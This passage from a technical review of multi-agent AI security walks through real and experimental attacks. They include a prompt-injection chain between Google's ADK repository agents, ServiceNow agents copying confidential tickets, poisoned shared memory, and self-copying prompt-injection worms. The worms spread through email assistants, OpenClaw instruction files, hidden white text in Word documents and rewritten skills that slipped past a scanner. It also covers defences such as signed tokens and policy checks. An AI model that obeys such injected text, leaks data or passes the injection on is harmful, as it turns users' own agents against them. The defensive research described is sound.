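Lisichkin tested the first path in a replica of Google's set-up, using one of their own accounts as adk-bot. Some of the steps had already occurred in the real repository. Another researcher had made Google's triage agent post a marker the researcher had chosen, and the automated reviewer had approved changes at a collaborator's genuine request.

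| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| An outsider's text controls what the triage agent posts | Another researcher did this in Google's repository |
| The agent's comment starts the privileged agent | Lisichkin did this in the replica |
| The attacker forges a record of approval | Lisichkin did this in a test project |
| A maintainer believes the record and merges malicious code | Nobody tested this |
| A hostile issue leads to theft of adk-bot's access token | Lisichkin recorded a video of the full chain |
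| The thief uses that token to change the toolkit's main code | Unknown, because the token's permissions are not public |
| The thief uses the cloud key | Nobody tested this, but Google confirmed that the key gave access to its Vertex AI platform |

Lisichkin was careful about the last two rows. The fix agent's workflow declared permission to write to the repository's contents, but that declaration applies only to the job's temporary token, and the agent was using adk-bot's token instead. An outsider also couldn't tell how much access the cloud account had. Google later said that the key belonged to a project used only to manage its GitHub work, and that code from the repository went through a further internal import and review before it reached Google's own codebase.

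Lisichkin does not report any malicious use of either path. But the second report to Google came with a log of other people's injection attempts in the same repository, so outsiders were already trying the first step of the attack.

### Whether Google's judgement was fair

Google accepted the first report the day after it arrived, and later hardened the repository. By 2 July it had also removed the workflows behind the second path. It gave Lisichkin an honourable mention for the first report but no money. Its reward panel said that a maintainer would still have had to merge the malicious pull request, and that Google doesn't pay for supply-chain attacks that depend on social engineering (deceiving a person). The panel had not yet ruled on the second report when Lisichkin published.

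The first decision seems fair as a judgement about supply-chain compromise. The attacker could not change the code, and nobody showed that a maintainer would fall for the forged record. Lisichkin also encouraged this decision by calling the result a "high-impact social engineering attack".

Social engineering is a poor fit for this attack, though. The victim of ordinary social engineering can check the attacker's lie against other records, but here the attacker would be rewriting those records, including the words of the victim's own colleagues. An outsider who can edit a maintainer's comments has broken the repository's access control, even if no one merges anything. The panel could have treated that as a separate, smaller flaw.

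The same reasoning would not justify rejecting the second report, because stealing the credentials did not require deceiving a person. Google's internal review of imported code might limit what a thief could do with adk-bot's token, but it would not limit what they could do with the cloud key. Pillar Security's *A WIF Of Fresh Access* describes another Google workflow in which a prompt injection in a public issue led to Editor access, a broad set of rights over a cloud project. The key in the ADK repository may have been much weaker, but only Google can tell how much access it gave.

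Google has moved faster when an attacker could clearly change code. Hackread's *Google Fixes CVSS 10 Gemini CLI Vulnerability Enabling GitHub Issue-Based RCE* describes an attack that Pillar demonstrated in April 2026 on the repository of Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent. The attack needed only one agent. The attacker could use stolen keys to trigger further workflows and eventually gain permission to change the code. Google released a security advisory and patches within eight days of Pillar's initial report.

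### The claim to be first

Pillar calls the ADK flaw the first practical case of one agent exploiting another in production. The strongest counterexample involves ServiceNow, whose software many companies use to manage support tickets and other internal work. The Hacker News (2025) reported that case in November 2025, nine months before Pillar published.

Aaron Costello, then at the security firm AppOmni, examined Now Assist, ServiceNow's AI product. Its agents can find and call one another when one can't handle a task alone. By default, agents deployed to the same chat channel join the same team and can discover each other, often without the administrator realising.

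Costello created a user who could open tickets but could not read anyone else's, then used that account to open a ticket with hostile instructions in its description. When an administrator had an agent categorise the ticket, the agent read the instructions, which required actions it could not perform alone. The system found a more capable agent that could create and update records. Together, the agents copied the contents of a confidential ticket into the attacker's ticket, where the attacker could read them. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. In other tests, Costello got agents to give a malicious user the administrator role and to send data out by email.

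ServiceNow told Costello that the agents were behaving as intended, and updated its documentation. Each setting worked as designed, but few customers would expect the combination to let a ticket's author use an administrator's rights.

In both cases, an outsider or a junior user wrote text that a less privileged agent read, and a more privileged agent acted on it. Earlier, in September 2025, Johann Rehberger showed that coding agents on the same computer could loosen one another's security settings (Willison, 2025).

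Pillar's case differs from Costello's in that Google's agents were already in service and open to anyone with a GitHub account, while Costello chose which agents to deploy and then attacked them. But Lisichkin demonstrated the jump from one agent to the other only in a replica, so calling it "exploitation" is an overstatement. The AI Agent Index, a catalogue of agent products hosted at MIT, lists Costello's finding as "risk research, not an incident report", a label that would also suit Lisichkin's. OECD's *AI Agent-to-Agent Attack Exposes Security Flaws in Google's ADK for Python* classes the ADK case as an incident, but that entry is AI-generated and identifies no victim.

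In *I'll just call you*, a poster for the DEF CON hacker conference, Lisichkin makes the more modest and more defensible claim that this was "one of the first documented" agent-to-agent paths towards a supply-chain compromise.

### One edit permission in Dialogflow

A month before Pillar's publication, another security firm, Varonis, described a Google flaw that let an attacker move between agents without misleading any model. *Rogue Agent* (2026) concerns Dialogflow CX, a Google Cloud service that companies use to build customer-service chatbots. A feature called Code Blocks lets developers add their own Python code to a chatbot. Google ran that code in a single execution environment shared by every chatbot in a customer's project that used the feature.

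The attacker needed only permission to edit one chatbot's playbooks (conversation plans). With it, they could add code that overwrote the file that ran everyone's Code Blocks. The attacker's version then ran each time a customer wrote to any of the affected chatbots. It could copy the conversation so far and make the chatbot ask the customer to log in again, which would give the attacker the password. The attacker could then restore the original code block, so the settings looked normal while the altered file stayed in place. Google's logs did not record the overwrite.

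Varonis reported the flaw in November 2025. Google released a first fix in April 2026 and a complete one in June, and Varonis knows of no attack that used it. As The Hacker News (2026) pointed out, exploiting this flaw required a malicious insider or a hijacked developer account, whereas anyone who could file a pull request or an issue could exploit the ADK flaws.

In both cases, the agents shared something that the permission settings did not account for: a runtime environment in Dialogflow and a trusted account in the ADK repository. A Dialogflow administrator who limited an employee's permission to one chatbot could reasonably, but wrongly, expect any damage to stay there. The ADK team could make the same mistake after limiting the triage agent to three harmless tools. Training models to resist injection would not have helped Dialogflow's customers, who needed Google to keep one chatbot's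 code from altering the software that ran the others.

### Repairs that follow from the facts

#### Separate identities

The ADK team used one account, adk-bot, for agents with very different exposure to strangers. A shared account must have every permission that any of its agents needs, so an attacker who controls the most exposed agent can use the permissions of the most powerful one. Sharing an account also makes activity harder to trace, because a comment from adk-bot doesn't show which agent wrote it. Lisichkin recommends giving each agent its own identity with narrow permissions and keeping agents off human accounts.

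The triage agent would have failed the dispatcher's check if it had used a bot identity without collaborator status. But if maintainers later added the bot to the list of trusted accounts so that one agent could call another, the triage agent could trigger the privileged agent again.

#### Narrow tokens

If the triage agent had posted its comments with the job's temporary token, GitHub's rule against loops would have stopped the first path between the second and third steps. The same change to the analysis agent would have stopped it from starting the fix agent. A temporary token is also less useful to an attacker who steals it. The cloud key and the API key should not have been on a runner where an agent was reading strangers' text, or at least not where the agent's commands could reach them.

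The first path shows two limits of narrowing an agent's tools and permissions. The triage agent's tools were already about as narrow as they could be, but it could still post comments, and that was enough because other software treated comments as commands. And GitHub's permission to write to issues covers both posting a new comment and rewriting somebody else's. A team that wants an agent only to post new comments has to put ordinary software between the agent and the token, and must not also give the agent a way to run commands that can read the token.

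#### Authorisation that follows the original requester

The most direct repair is for the dispatcher to check whose action led to the comment. An outsider started the triage run by opening a pull request, and GitHub records which account did so. If the dispatcher traced the comment back to that event, it would find that the requester had no right to start the privileged agent, and it would refuse regardless of whose name was on the comment. Ordinary software would have to keep the record linking the comment to the pull request, since an agent under an attacker's control could name any requester. Lisichkin similarly asks for a control between agents that "a prompt injection can't forge".

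The ServiceNow case shows that "requester" needs a careful definition. Now Assist agents normally run with the rights of the person who started the interaction, so authorisation already followed the requester. The attack worked because the requester was an administrator. OMNI-Leak had the same structure, with a privileged user asking an innocent question. To stop these attacks, the system must also track who wrote the text the agent read and apply the rule David C endorsed, refusing any action that the text's author has no right to take. In the ServiceNow case, this would have blocked the copying, because the ticket's author could not read the confidential ticket.

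Applied strictly, that rule would also block useful work such as the invoice run. Costello recommends the less strict approach of running tools that alter records or send email in a supervised mode, where the user reviews each action before it happens. The administrator who had asked only to categorise a ticket would then have seen a request to copy text from a different ticket.

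## Poisoned memory in a four-agent pipeline

Most of the repairs suggested for Google's repository give the final decision about a privileged action to ordinary software instead of a language model. *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (Safin, Zisad and colleagues, 2026) measures what such a check achieves when an attacker already controls the agent that reviews actions.

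### Two attacks on an approval

The pipeline has four agents, built in LangGraph, an open-source framework that represents a workflow as a graph of steps that read and update shared state. The supervisor takes the planner's place, but it is a fixed script that calls the other agents in a set order, so no text can make it call a different one. The researcher retrieves and summarises documents, the validator judges whether the task should go ahead, and the executor carries it out. Only the researcher and the validator call a language model, a 31-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4. The executor works on a sandboxed database of 1,000 message headers from the Enron emails, a public collection of one company's internal mail. The sandbox records every change the executor makes.

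The test used 60 tasks covering 13 kinds of action. The researchers labelled 36 of the tasks safe and 24 unsafe. In the main experiments, they ran every task once with each of three random seeds, so each condition had 180 trials, 108 safe and 72 unsafe.

In the first attack, shared-memory poisoning, one false entry in the shared state leads to a real action:

1. The supervisor receives an unsafe task and calls the researcher.
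2. The researcher adds a summary to the shared state.
3. A compromised routine, which has replaced the validator, writes an approval into the state without consulting any model.
4. The executor reads the approval and performs the action on the email database.

Without defences, this happened in every unsafe trial. That result was almost inevitable, because the routine always approves and an undefended executor accepts any approval. The 100% rate confirms that nothing else in the pipeline prevented it, but does not measure how often an attacker could get a false approval into the state. The name is slightly misleading, since no agent reads a planted memory and acts on it.

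The second attack does test a model's judgement. The researcher retrieves a document containing a forged approval, a confidence score and a claim about where the approval came from. The validator then reads the researcher's summary without knowing its source. Even with every defence off, the validator approved none of the unsafe tasks. But it also refused 64 of the 108 safe ones, apparently because the forged approval looked suspicious. That would suit an attacker who only wanted to disrupt the work. Safin and colleagues don't report how often the validator refused safe tasks when the documents were clean, so some of those refusals may have had nothing to do with the attack.

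### A signed token and a separate policy

The authorisation layer sits in front of the executor's tools and has two parts, a signed token and a policy check.

The token accompanies the validator's approval. It names one task and its scope, meaning the data that the action may touch, and it carries a nonce, a value that the system accepts only once. A signature covers all of this. The signing method, HMAC, mixes the contents with a secret key to produce a short tag:

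tag = HMAC(secret key; task, scope, nonce)

Anyone who changes the task or the scope needs the key to produce a matching tag. Before it acts, the executor goes through these checks:

1. It verifies the tag, which establishes that somebody with the key made the token.
2. It compares the task and scope in the token with the action it is about to perform.
3. It confirms that nobody has used the token before.
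4. It asks a policy oracle, a separate piece of software, whether the rules permit this action on this data.

The last check doesn't rely on the validator because the oracle never receives the validator's reasons or the retrieved document. In the stricter of the two versions tested, the oracle gets only the proposed action and its scope and looks them up in a list, so a persuasive document can't sway its decision. But the executor has to send the oracle exactly the action it will run, or a compromised agent could describe one action and perform another.

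Safin and colleagues measure failures at execution and at validation. The unsafe action rate is the share of unsafe tasks that reach execution. The Judgment Bypass Rate is the share of attacked unsafe tasks in which the validator's genuine review was missing or the injected claim overrode it. In the poisoning trials, the attacker held the signing key. The token-only and policy-check-only tests used a single seed, so each of those two rows is based on 60 trials.

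| Attack | Defence | Unsafe tasks executed | Safe tasks blocked | Reviews bypassed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned memory | None | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Poisoned memory | Token only | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Poisoned memory | Policy check only | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Poisoned memory | Token and policy check | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Forged approval | None | 0% | 59.3% | 0% |
| Forged approval | Token and policy check | 0% | 49.1% | 0% |
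| Forged approval | Token, policy check and observer | 0% | 7.4% | 4.2% |

The token alone stopped nothing, because an attacker with the key can sign a token for any task, including a forbidden one. That is a reason to keep the key away from the validator, for example in a small signing service. With HMAC, the same key makes and verifies tags, so the executor's copy needs protecting too. Tokens are still worth keeping, because an attacker who can write to shared state but lacks the key should fail at the first check, though nobody tested that here.

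The policy check let no unsafe task through in the main runs, but its policy copied the labels that the researchers used to grade the trials, so a working check had to get this result. The researchers then repeated the attacks with a handwritten list of permitted actions and scopes that did not use the labels, and again no unsafe task got through. This is better evidence, but the same group wrote the tasks and the list, and the list agreed with the labels on all 60 tasks.

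In the defended poisoning trials, the validator approved everything, and the policy check alone blocked every unsafe task and allowed every safe one. On these tasks, the pipeline would have been just as safe without the validator, and more useful. But real work includes requests whose safety depends on details that no list of actions covers, and the test seems to have contained none.

The policy check applies a fixed rule and gives the same answer each time, so more trials of the same kind wouldn't tell us much about it. A pipeline this small can't show whether people can write an equally good policy for a real company, with thousands of kinds of request they haven't seen. Sample size does matter for the validator, which checked 24 different unsafe tasks three times each. Even if those tasks were a random sample of real requests, zero wrong approvals would be compatible with a true error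 rate of about 12%. All the results also come from one model and one framework.

### The invoice run with both checks in place

Suppose the office assistant gains a validator that reviews each payment. The hostile email has already put the attacker's account number into the caterer's record. The validator reads what looks like a normal invoice for £1,150 and approves it. The approval token lists ledger row 2, the caterer, the amount, the account number and a fresh nonce. Ordinary software in front of the bank finds the token genuine, unused and consistent with the request, because the validator did approve this payment.

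The policy check would stop this fraud only if the policy included the limit on arguments mentioned earlier, so that the payment agent could pay only accounts on an approved supplier list. A rule that lets the agent pay suppliers up to £2,000 would allow the fraud, because paying a supplier is permitted and the amount is within the limit. The 60 test tasks could be sorted by action and scope, but here the harm lies in a single value, the account being paid.

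That list has to be stored where no agent can write to it. If the retrieval agent can update it from emails, the attacker's account number will be on it before the payment agent checks it. A supplier that really has changed banks will go unpaid until a person corrects the list. That delay seems tolerable for payments but might not be for every action an assistant takes.

### What the observer removes

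Authorisation can stop an action that the validator wrongly approved, but it can't restore a safe task that the validator wrongly refused. The drop from 59.3% to 49.1% in the table is therefore variation in the model's answers. To reduce these refusals, Safin and colleagues added an observer between the researcher and the validator. The observer is another call to the same model, prompted to flag claims that another agent has already approved the task or that further oversight is unnecessary, as well as claims that treat confidence or authority as settled fact. It deletes those claims and keeps the rest of the summary, but it can't approve or block anything.

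The validator blocked 53 of the 108 safe tasks (49%) without the observer and 8 (7%) with it. This drop is much larger than the ten-point difference between the two runs without the observer, although the 49% is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 28% to 70%.

The validator also approved 3 of the 72 unsafe tasks, having approved none before. The researchers' explanation is that the obvious forgery had made it reject tasks wholesale, whereas without the forgery it judged each task on its merits and sometimes made mistakes. The policy check stopped all three. A team that installed the observer without a policy check would probably have completed 45 more legitimate tasks but also allowed three unsafe actions.

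These forgeries were easy to detect. In a separate test on 120 matched summaries, half of them clean, the observer gave every clean summary an injection score of 0 and every hostile one a score of 1. Safin and colleagues warn against expecting the same result with an attacker who adapts. The observer could fail on the caterer's email, for example. It would delete the claim that the accounts department had approved the change but keep the new account number, because it preserves other details. The record that reaches the validator would then contain one less suspicious claim.

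### Preferences that wait, and loops

The experiment starts after the attacker has corrupted the shared state. Trail of Bits' pajaMAS demonstrations, published in 2025, show how that corruption can happen. In one of them, a web agent has a tool for saving user preferences. The user asks it to open a page, and the page's text leads it to save a preference for handing any code it finds on websites to the code agent without asking. Nothing harmful happens during that request. Later, the user asks for a page about birds that contains code. The web agent follows the saved preference, and the code agent runs the code.

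By then the pipeline treats the stranger's text as the user's own preference. This is the same boundary laundering as in the invoice example, but with a delay that makes it harder to investigate. Someone who examined only the second request would see an agent doing what its user apparently wanted.

Another demonstration spreads the attack over three pages. The first plants the preference. The second contains the user's medical records, which enter the agent's context. The third contains incomplete code. The web agent fills it in with the medical data and passes it to the code agent, which sends the data out. A check on any single request would miss the combination.

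Loops between agents let one hijack prepare the next. The code agent in these demonstrations can create web pages, the web agent can read them, and the web agent can call the code agent:

1. The user asks for a summary of a hostile page, and the web agent passes the page's code to the code agent.
2. The code agent runs it, which puts a new page on a local server.
3. A comment in the code directs the code agent to have the web agent visit that page.
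4. The web agent reads the page and saves a harmful preference.
5. When the user later asks about another page containing code, the web agent hands it over for execution.

The attacker wrote every stage in advance, so the instructions do not copy themselves from agent to agent. But the page in step 4 came from inside the system, so a filter that inspects only outside websites might never examine it. Deleting the preference but leaving the server running leaves the source of the preference in place.

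Trail of Bits suggests restricting memory to a few predefined values. A weather assistant, for instance, needs to remember only "Fahrenheit" or "Celsius". This would stop the attack completely wherever the allowed values can be listed in advance, but a supplier's payment terms can't be listed this way.

The demonstrations come without success rates. *MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) provides some for single agents with long-term memory. It contains 310 cases, each with a task in which hostile content could enter memory, a later innocent task that might trigger it, and a request to clean up. The researchers ran every case on 24 combinations of agent software, memory system and model, including GPT-5.5. In one example similar to the invoice fraud, a supplier's onboarding document includes a payment procedure valid only until 30 June. The agent saves the procedure without the date,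 and in July it sends a payment to an obsolete account.

On average, the hostile content was still in memory after the first task in 84.2% of cases. The agent recalled it during the later task in 76.1%, it influenced the agent's decisions in 53.7%, and the agent caused the specified harm in 50.3%. The largest single drop came when the agent decided whether to act on what it had recalled, though storage and recall together filtered out about as many cases. The 84.2% may overstate what an outsider with an email account could manage, because in some cases the attacker speaks to the agent directly as a user. The benchmark also assumes that the content reaches the agent. Still, 50.3% is a high rate for 2026 models, and it suggests that it isn't hard to get a false entry into memory like the one Safin and colleagues inserted directly.

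### Merging rules and different views of the same state

When several agents write to shared state at about the same time, the framework needs a rule for combining what they wrote, which LangGraph calls a reducer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes three common ones. Under last-write-wins, the agent that finishes last overwrites the field. Under append, every entry goes onto a list. A merge function is custom code that combines the entries, for instance by averaging scores or counting votes.

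Suppose the retrieval agent takes the caterer's account number from the inbox while another agent looks it up in the supplier register. With last-write-wins, whether the fraud succeeds depends on which agent writes its number last. With append, both numbers are kept. A validator that reads the whole list will find the conflict, but a payment agent that takes the latest entry won't. A merge function could act as a defence by comparing the numbers and halting the run if they differ.

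Agents can also see different versions of the shared state because its fields follow different update rules. A workflow might overwrite its summary but append to its message history. If an observer replaces a hostile summary with a clean one, the validator reads the clean version and approves. The hostile version stays in the history, where an executor that uses a language model may read and follow it, even though each agent has read the shared state correctly. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) lists a related risk, that sensitive facts one agent puts in shared working memory stay visible to the others. A generative model proposed the paper's initial list of threats and an expert then reviewed it, so the entry is a plausible warning and not a record of attacks.

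Mistakes in these rules occur in real projects. *Automated Safety Analysis for Agentic Workflows* (2026) lists bugs that developers have since fixed, including lost updates and a message channel with no reducer, where one write erased the whole history. In another bug, concurrent runs shared a single slot for the run's ID, so a person's approval could resume the wrong run. A token bound to its task should prevent this, provided the executor compares the token with the run it is about to resume.

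### Finding what came from a bad entry

Deleting the false supplier record may not undo the attack. By the time anyone notices, the retrieval agent may have copied the account number into the ledger, and the planner may have included it in a monthly summary. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for poisoned memory, distinguishes persistence, in which the original entry remains, from propagation, in which later sessions write the poisoned content into new or previously harmless entries. A search for the original text could miss a reworded copy.

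Provenance makes the search easier. *memorywire* (2026), a proposed standard format for memory operations, stores the source of each entry. Its evaluation planted 30 poisoned entries of five kinds in a memory store and compared seven ways of cleaning up. The score combined the share of poison removed (ER), the share of useful memory kept (UR) and resistance to the poison's return (RR):

score = [2 × ER × UR / (ER + UR)] × RR

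Doing nothing scores zero because ER is zero, and wiping the whole store scores zero because UR is zero. Deleting everything from untrusted sources did best, at 0.64. Detectors that examined only the content scored 0.036 because they check for signs of injection and leaked secrets, and a plausible false fact contains neither. Deletion by source removed four of the five kinds of poison, but not poison embedded in an otherwise legitimate entry, where the source doesn't show which part to keep.

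An agent asked to clean its own memory often damages it. In tests by Chen and colleagues, agents removed or neutralised the hostile content in 86.3% of poisoned cases but kept all the required legitimate memories in only 62.5%, and did both in 56.1%. Results varied widely between setups. With GPT-5.5 and the memory system A-MEM, repair succeeded in 93% of cases under one agent program, OpenClaw, and in 24% under another, Hermes, so a company can't infer much about its own system from the model alone.

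*PropGuard* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes software for tracing contamination between agents. The software draws a graph with a node for each agent in each round and an arrow wherever one state fed into another. Starting from suspicious nodes, a trained inspector follows the arrows to find the affected region. A diagnosis step then identifies the harmful nodes and treats those with no harmful predecessor as the sources. The software repairs the sources and reruns everything that depended on them. For agents connected in a chain, this cut the success rate of memory attacks from 29.3% to 6.7%. However, the inspector was trained on simulated attacks whose true paths were known, and a company investigating a real incident would not know the true path.

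Even a good trace has limits. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, recommends that any claim of recovery state which items derived from the bad entry have been repaired and tested, and which remain out of reach. For the invoice assistant, those items would include the supplier record, the ledger row, the summary and any payment the bank has already made.

### Restarting the agents

The simplest remedy seems to be restarting the poisoned agent. *DynaTrust* (2026) describes a system that replaces a distrusted agent with a copy that has the same role and abilities but none of its memory, and then isolates the original. This works if the poison was in the agent's private memory, but if it was in the shared ledger, the new copy will read it on its first task.

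Restoring an earlier version of the shared state undoes the poisoning, as long as the attacker couldn't reach the backup. *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (2026) reports that protected storage allowed full restoration after all eight attacks it tested, but that an attack could also destroy backups the agent itself could reach. Every restoration in the paper's main comparison also lost the one legitimate update that the test had inserted after the backup.

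A restored state can also fail to match the outside world. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this on an invoice workflow in LangGraph. The user approves a payment and the framework saves a checkpoint. The payment goes through, but an attacker who controls the receipt service returns an error, so the step never finishes and no new checkpoint records the payment. When the workflow resumes from the saved state, the invoice still appears approved and unpaid, and the agent pays it again.

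Changing the order of the action and the record doesn't solve this. Wu and colleagues built 96 small workflows that paid money, sent messages or changed resources, and interrupted each one between the action and the record of it. When the action came first, 90 of the workflows went wrong on recovery, typically by repeating the action. When the record came first, 93 went wrong because the restored agent skipped an action that had never happened.

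Single-use tokens have the same problem. If the list of used nonces is part of the saved state, a rollback makes a used token valid again. Keeping the list outside the checkpoint prevents the second payment, but a crash just after the executor marks the token as used could leave the invoice unpaid. It is more reliable to send the nonce to the bank with the payment and have the bank refuse a second request that carries it, which is a form of the idempotency guarantee that Wu and colleagues recommend. PropGuard's method of rerunning the affected steps needs the same precaution. Without it, an investigator who repairs the caterer's record and replays the week's work could pay the printer twice.

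## Instructions that copy themselves from agent to agent

Trail of Bits's loop between agents ended when the attacker's prepared stages ran out. Some injections avoid that limit by including an extra instruction to copy the whole injection into whatever the agent writes next. Each agent that obeys makes the next copy, so the attacker writes the text only once. Researchers call this a worm, after the programs that spread between computers without anyone installing them.

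### The four steps of a copy

An instruction spreads only if an agent reads it, obeys it, and copies it, or a link to it, into output that another agent will read. An agent is infected once it has obeyed the instruction and will pass it on.

The hostile email in the invoice example could not spread this way. The retrieval agent reduces it to a supplier, an amount and an account number, which leaves no room for instructions, and the payment agent's output goes to a bank. But if the company adds a third tool agent that answers suppliers' emails, a hostile message can leave the company inside a reply, and some of those suppliers will have AI assistants that read their mail too.

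Email makes the copying step unusually easy because many mail programs quote the original message under a reply, so the assistant may not need to copy anything itself. The worm's spread then depends mainly on whether the next assistant reads and obeys the quoted text.

### Email assistants and agent towns in 2024

*Here Comes The AI Worm* (2024) describes an early example, which the researchers named Morris II after a worm that spread across the internet in 1988. It targets assistants that use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). In these assistants, software searches a store of documents, here the user's old emails, and adds the best matches to the model's input. Nassi, one of the researchers, explains the attack in a passage that Schneier quotes in *LLM Prompt Injection Worm*. The attacker's email stays in the store until a user's question retrieves it. The model, GPT-4 or Gemini Pro in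 these tests, then follows the instructions in the email and puts personal data from the mailbox into its answer. When the assistant sends that answer to someone else, the answer enters the recipient's store and can infect the next assistant in the same way.

An infected email can sit in the store for weeks before anything happens. The assistant will read it only if the search selects it, so an attacker would want text that matches many ordinary questions.

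The researchers also hid the instructions in image files. According to IBM's *Researchers develop malicious AI ‘worm’ targeting generative AI systems*, they worked in a controlled environment and did not test any publicly available assistant, and nobody had seen the worm in the wild.

Later the same year, *Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) tested worms inside a single application. It simulated a chain of agents in which the first reads an email, a PDF or a web page and the others refine its output. The hostile text contained instructions for each agent to drop its own task and do a new one based on its role. It also included a shared note that the agents filled in as they passed it along. To steal data, a database agent added records to the note and a coding agent further down the chain sent them out.

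Lee and Tiwari compared the self-copying attack with a simpler one in which the first agent passed an order to the second. When agents saw only part of the earlier conversation, the simpler attack often failed to spread past the second agent, while the self-copying attack could continue down the chain. When all agents shared the full message history, copying mattered less for GPT-4o, raising the attack success rate by only 14% in most types of attack. This makes sense because every agent could already read the original text. For data theft in longer chains with a shared history, the simpler attack did about 8% better on average, probably because agents did not have to reproduce a long text while also doing their part of the theft.

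Restricting what agents can see of one another's work is usually a sensible precaution, and it lowered the worm's success rate by about 20%. But an attacker also has the most to gain from self-copying text when agents are restricted in this way.

GPT-4o was easier to infect overall than the older GPT-3.5 Turbo, even though it was better at recognising an attack. When attacks on GPT-4o failed, it was usually because the model ignored the malicious text. Attacks on GPT-3.5 Turbo more often failed because the model mangled the text, confused it with the user's request or did nothing. A more capable model may therefore be less likely to obey a worm but more likely to copy it accurately if it does, and only testing can show which effect is larger.

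In a second experiment, Lee and Tiwari simulated towns of 10 to 50 agents that talked in random pairs. They infected one agent with text that overrode its instructions, then counted how many others the text spread to. Each agent retrieved only three memories at a time, chosen partly by a model's rating of their importance. When the text also manipulated that rating, it spread through a town of ten in 4.7 turns on average and a town of 50 in about 11. Without the manipulation, the number of infected agents soon fell to zero, presumably because agents stopped retrieving the text and therefore stopped repeating it.

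If each agent has one conversation per turn, the number of infected agents can at most double each turn. Infecting ten agents then takes at least four turns, so the worm spread through the smallest town almost as fast as possible. Anything that multiplies each turn will take fewer turns per agent in a larger town, because doubling the population adds only a turn or so. Lee and Tiwari suggest that this pattern reflects more efficient spread in larger towns, but multiplication alone is enough to produce it.

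### A worm on OpenClaw agents

The 2024 experiments used assistants and towns that the researchers built themselves. *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested unmodified copies of OpenClaw, an open-source agent with more than 40,000 active installations. People run OpenClaw on their own machines, where it can execute commands, edit files and post in group chats. The *AgentWorm* experiments ran on an isolated network with a simulated chat channel, so they did not affect real users.

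OpenClaw keeps its operating instructions in a text file, which it loads into the model's prompt at the start of every session. The worm gets an agent to add two entries to this file. The first instructs the agent to run the attacker's task whenever a session starts, and the second instructs it to send the worm to others whenever it replies in a shared channel. An infected agent can converse with its target, answering doubts and trying again after a refusal, for up to three attempts of eight turns each.

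The worm could travel as a link to a web page, as a recommendation for a skill (an add-on package from a public marketplace), or as text that the agent copied out in full. Zhang and colleagues ran 2,250 trials with five models. A trial counted as a success only if the worm entered the victim's instruction file, ran a test task after a restart, and appeared in the victim's reply to an ordinary message in a new channel. Overall, 63% of trials succeeded, with rates ranging from 40% for Kimi-K2.5 to 84% for Minimax-M2.5. The worm was still in the file after five restarts in all 90 trials where this was checked.

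Skills were the most effective carrier, succeeding 82% of the time, compared with 55% for copied text and 51% for web links. Zhang and colleagues conclude that skills are a weakness in every model they tested. But they list pre-installed skill packages among the scripted parts of the experiment, so the 82% may not account for whether an agent would choose to install one.

In tests on chains of up to five further agents, the worm travelled an average of 4.8 steps as a skill, 4.1 as a link and 3.0 as copied text. Each model reworded the copied text slightly, which could turn an order from a coordinator into a suggestion from a colleague. A link avoids this problem because every victim fetches the same page. But a worm that relies on one page or one marketplace listing should stop spreading when somebody takes that page or listing down.

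The study applied the same method to Hermes Agent, a separate program that scans skills before installing them. The scanner blocked the original attacks every time. After the researchers rewrote the attacks, all three versions passed the scanner, and the worm succeeded in 57% of trials.

Zhang and colleagues expect a real worm to spread more slowly in an ordinary group chat, because human members might notice one agent asking another to edit its own instructions, and the receiving agent would also have other messages to attend to.

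### Word documents and OpenAI's simulated tools

In July 2026, Håkon Måløy described a worm that worked in a commercial product, Microsoft's Copilot for Word. The worm spreads through documents that contain hidden instructions. Joos (2026), in *A security researcher built a self-spreading worm that hides inside Word docs*, explains that the instructions are in tiny white text on a white background. This hides them from a person but not from Copilot, which discards colour and font size before it processes the text.

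When a user asks Copilot to draft a report from a document that contains hidden instructions, Copilot may follow the instructions and also copy them into the report. The report can then infect later documents, even if somebody has deleted the original. For example, instructions hidden in a market analysis from the internet could alter a company's financial report, and then any documents Copilot drafts from that report.

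Each time the worm spreads, someone has to choose an infected file as source material. Gridinsoft's *Copilot Word AI Worm Can Spread Hidden Prompts Between Documents* reports that just opening or sharing a file was not shown to activate the worm, and that there was no public evidence of attacks on real organisations. Måløy's demonstration showed that the copying works, but did not measure how far a worm would spread through an office.

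Microsoft had 144 days to work on a fix before Måløy published. Its changes made the original versions of the attack harder to use, but Willison (2026) notes in *AI Worming through Word* that no mitigation yet covered the full class of attack.

OpenAI published *Self-replicating prompt injections exist* on 25 September 2026. Its automated attacker, GPT-Red, had found such injections in June, during training for GPT-5.6. Cross (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* that they spread through emails, files, code comments and Slack messages. All the tools were simulated, and OpenAI saw no effects outside the simulations.

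In the simplest example, a user asks an assistant to reply to an email from a personal trainer and book a session. The email contains a hidden request to write the reply in Spanish and a request, with a clerical-sounding reason, to quote the entire message. The assistant does both, so its reply contains the injection. As with the caterer's false change of bank, each request looks harmless.

Other cases caused more damage. CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026), a Chinese trade-press report, describes a user who asked an agent to turn a set of data into a spreadsheet. A fake system warning in the data led the agent to delete reports and then copy the attack into a file. In the Slack example, a series of messages gradually led an agent running on GPT-5.5 away from the user's task, until it sent messages for the attacker and reposted the injection. The email and file cases used smaller models based on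 GPT-5.4-mini.

OpenAI had given the attacker an explicit goal of making a model repeat the injection in a public output, so the examples show that a deliberate search can find such texts, but not how common they are. They also show only one agent copying the injection, without a second agent reading and obeying the copy. OpenAI already uses GPT-Red's attacks to train its production models, and has now added self-copying to the attacker's goals.

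### A simple model of spread

Whether a worm dies out or takes over depends on how many new infections each infected agent causes. Let k be the number of agents that receive its output, and p the chance that each of them reads the text, obeys it and passes it on. The average number of new infections is then

R = k × p

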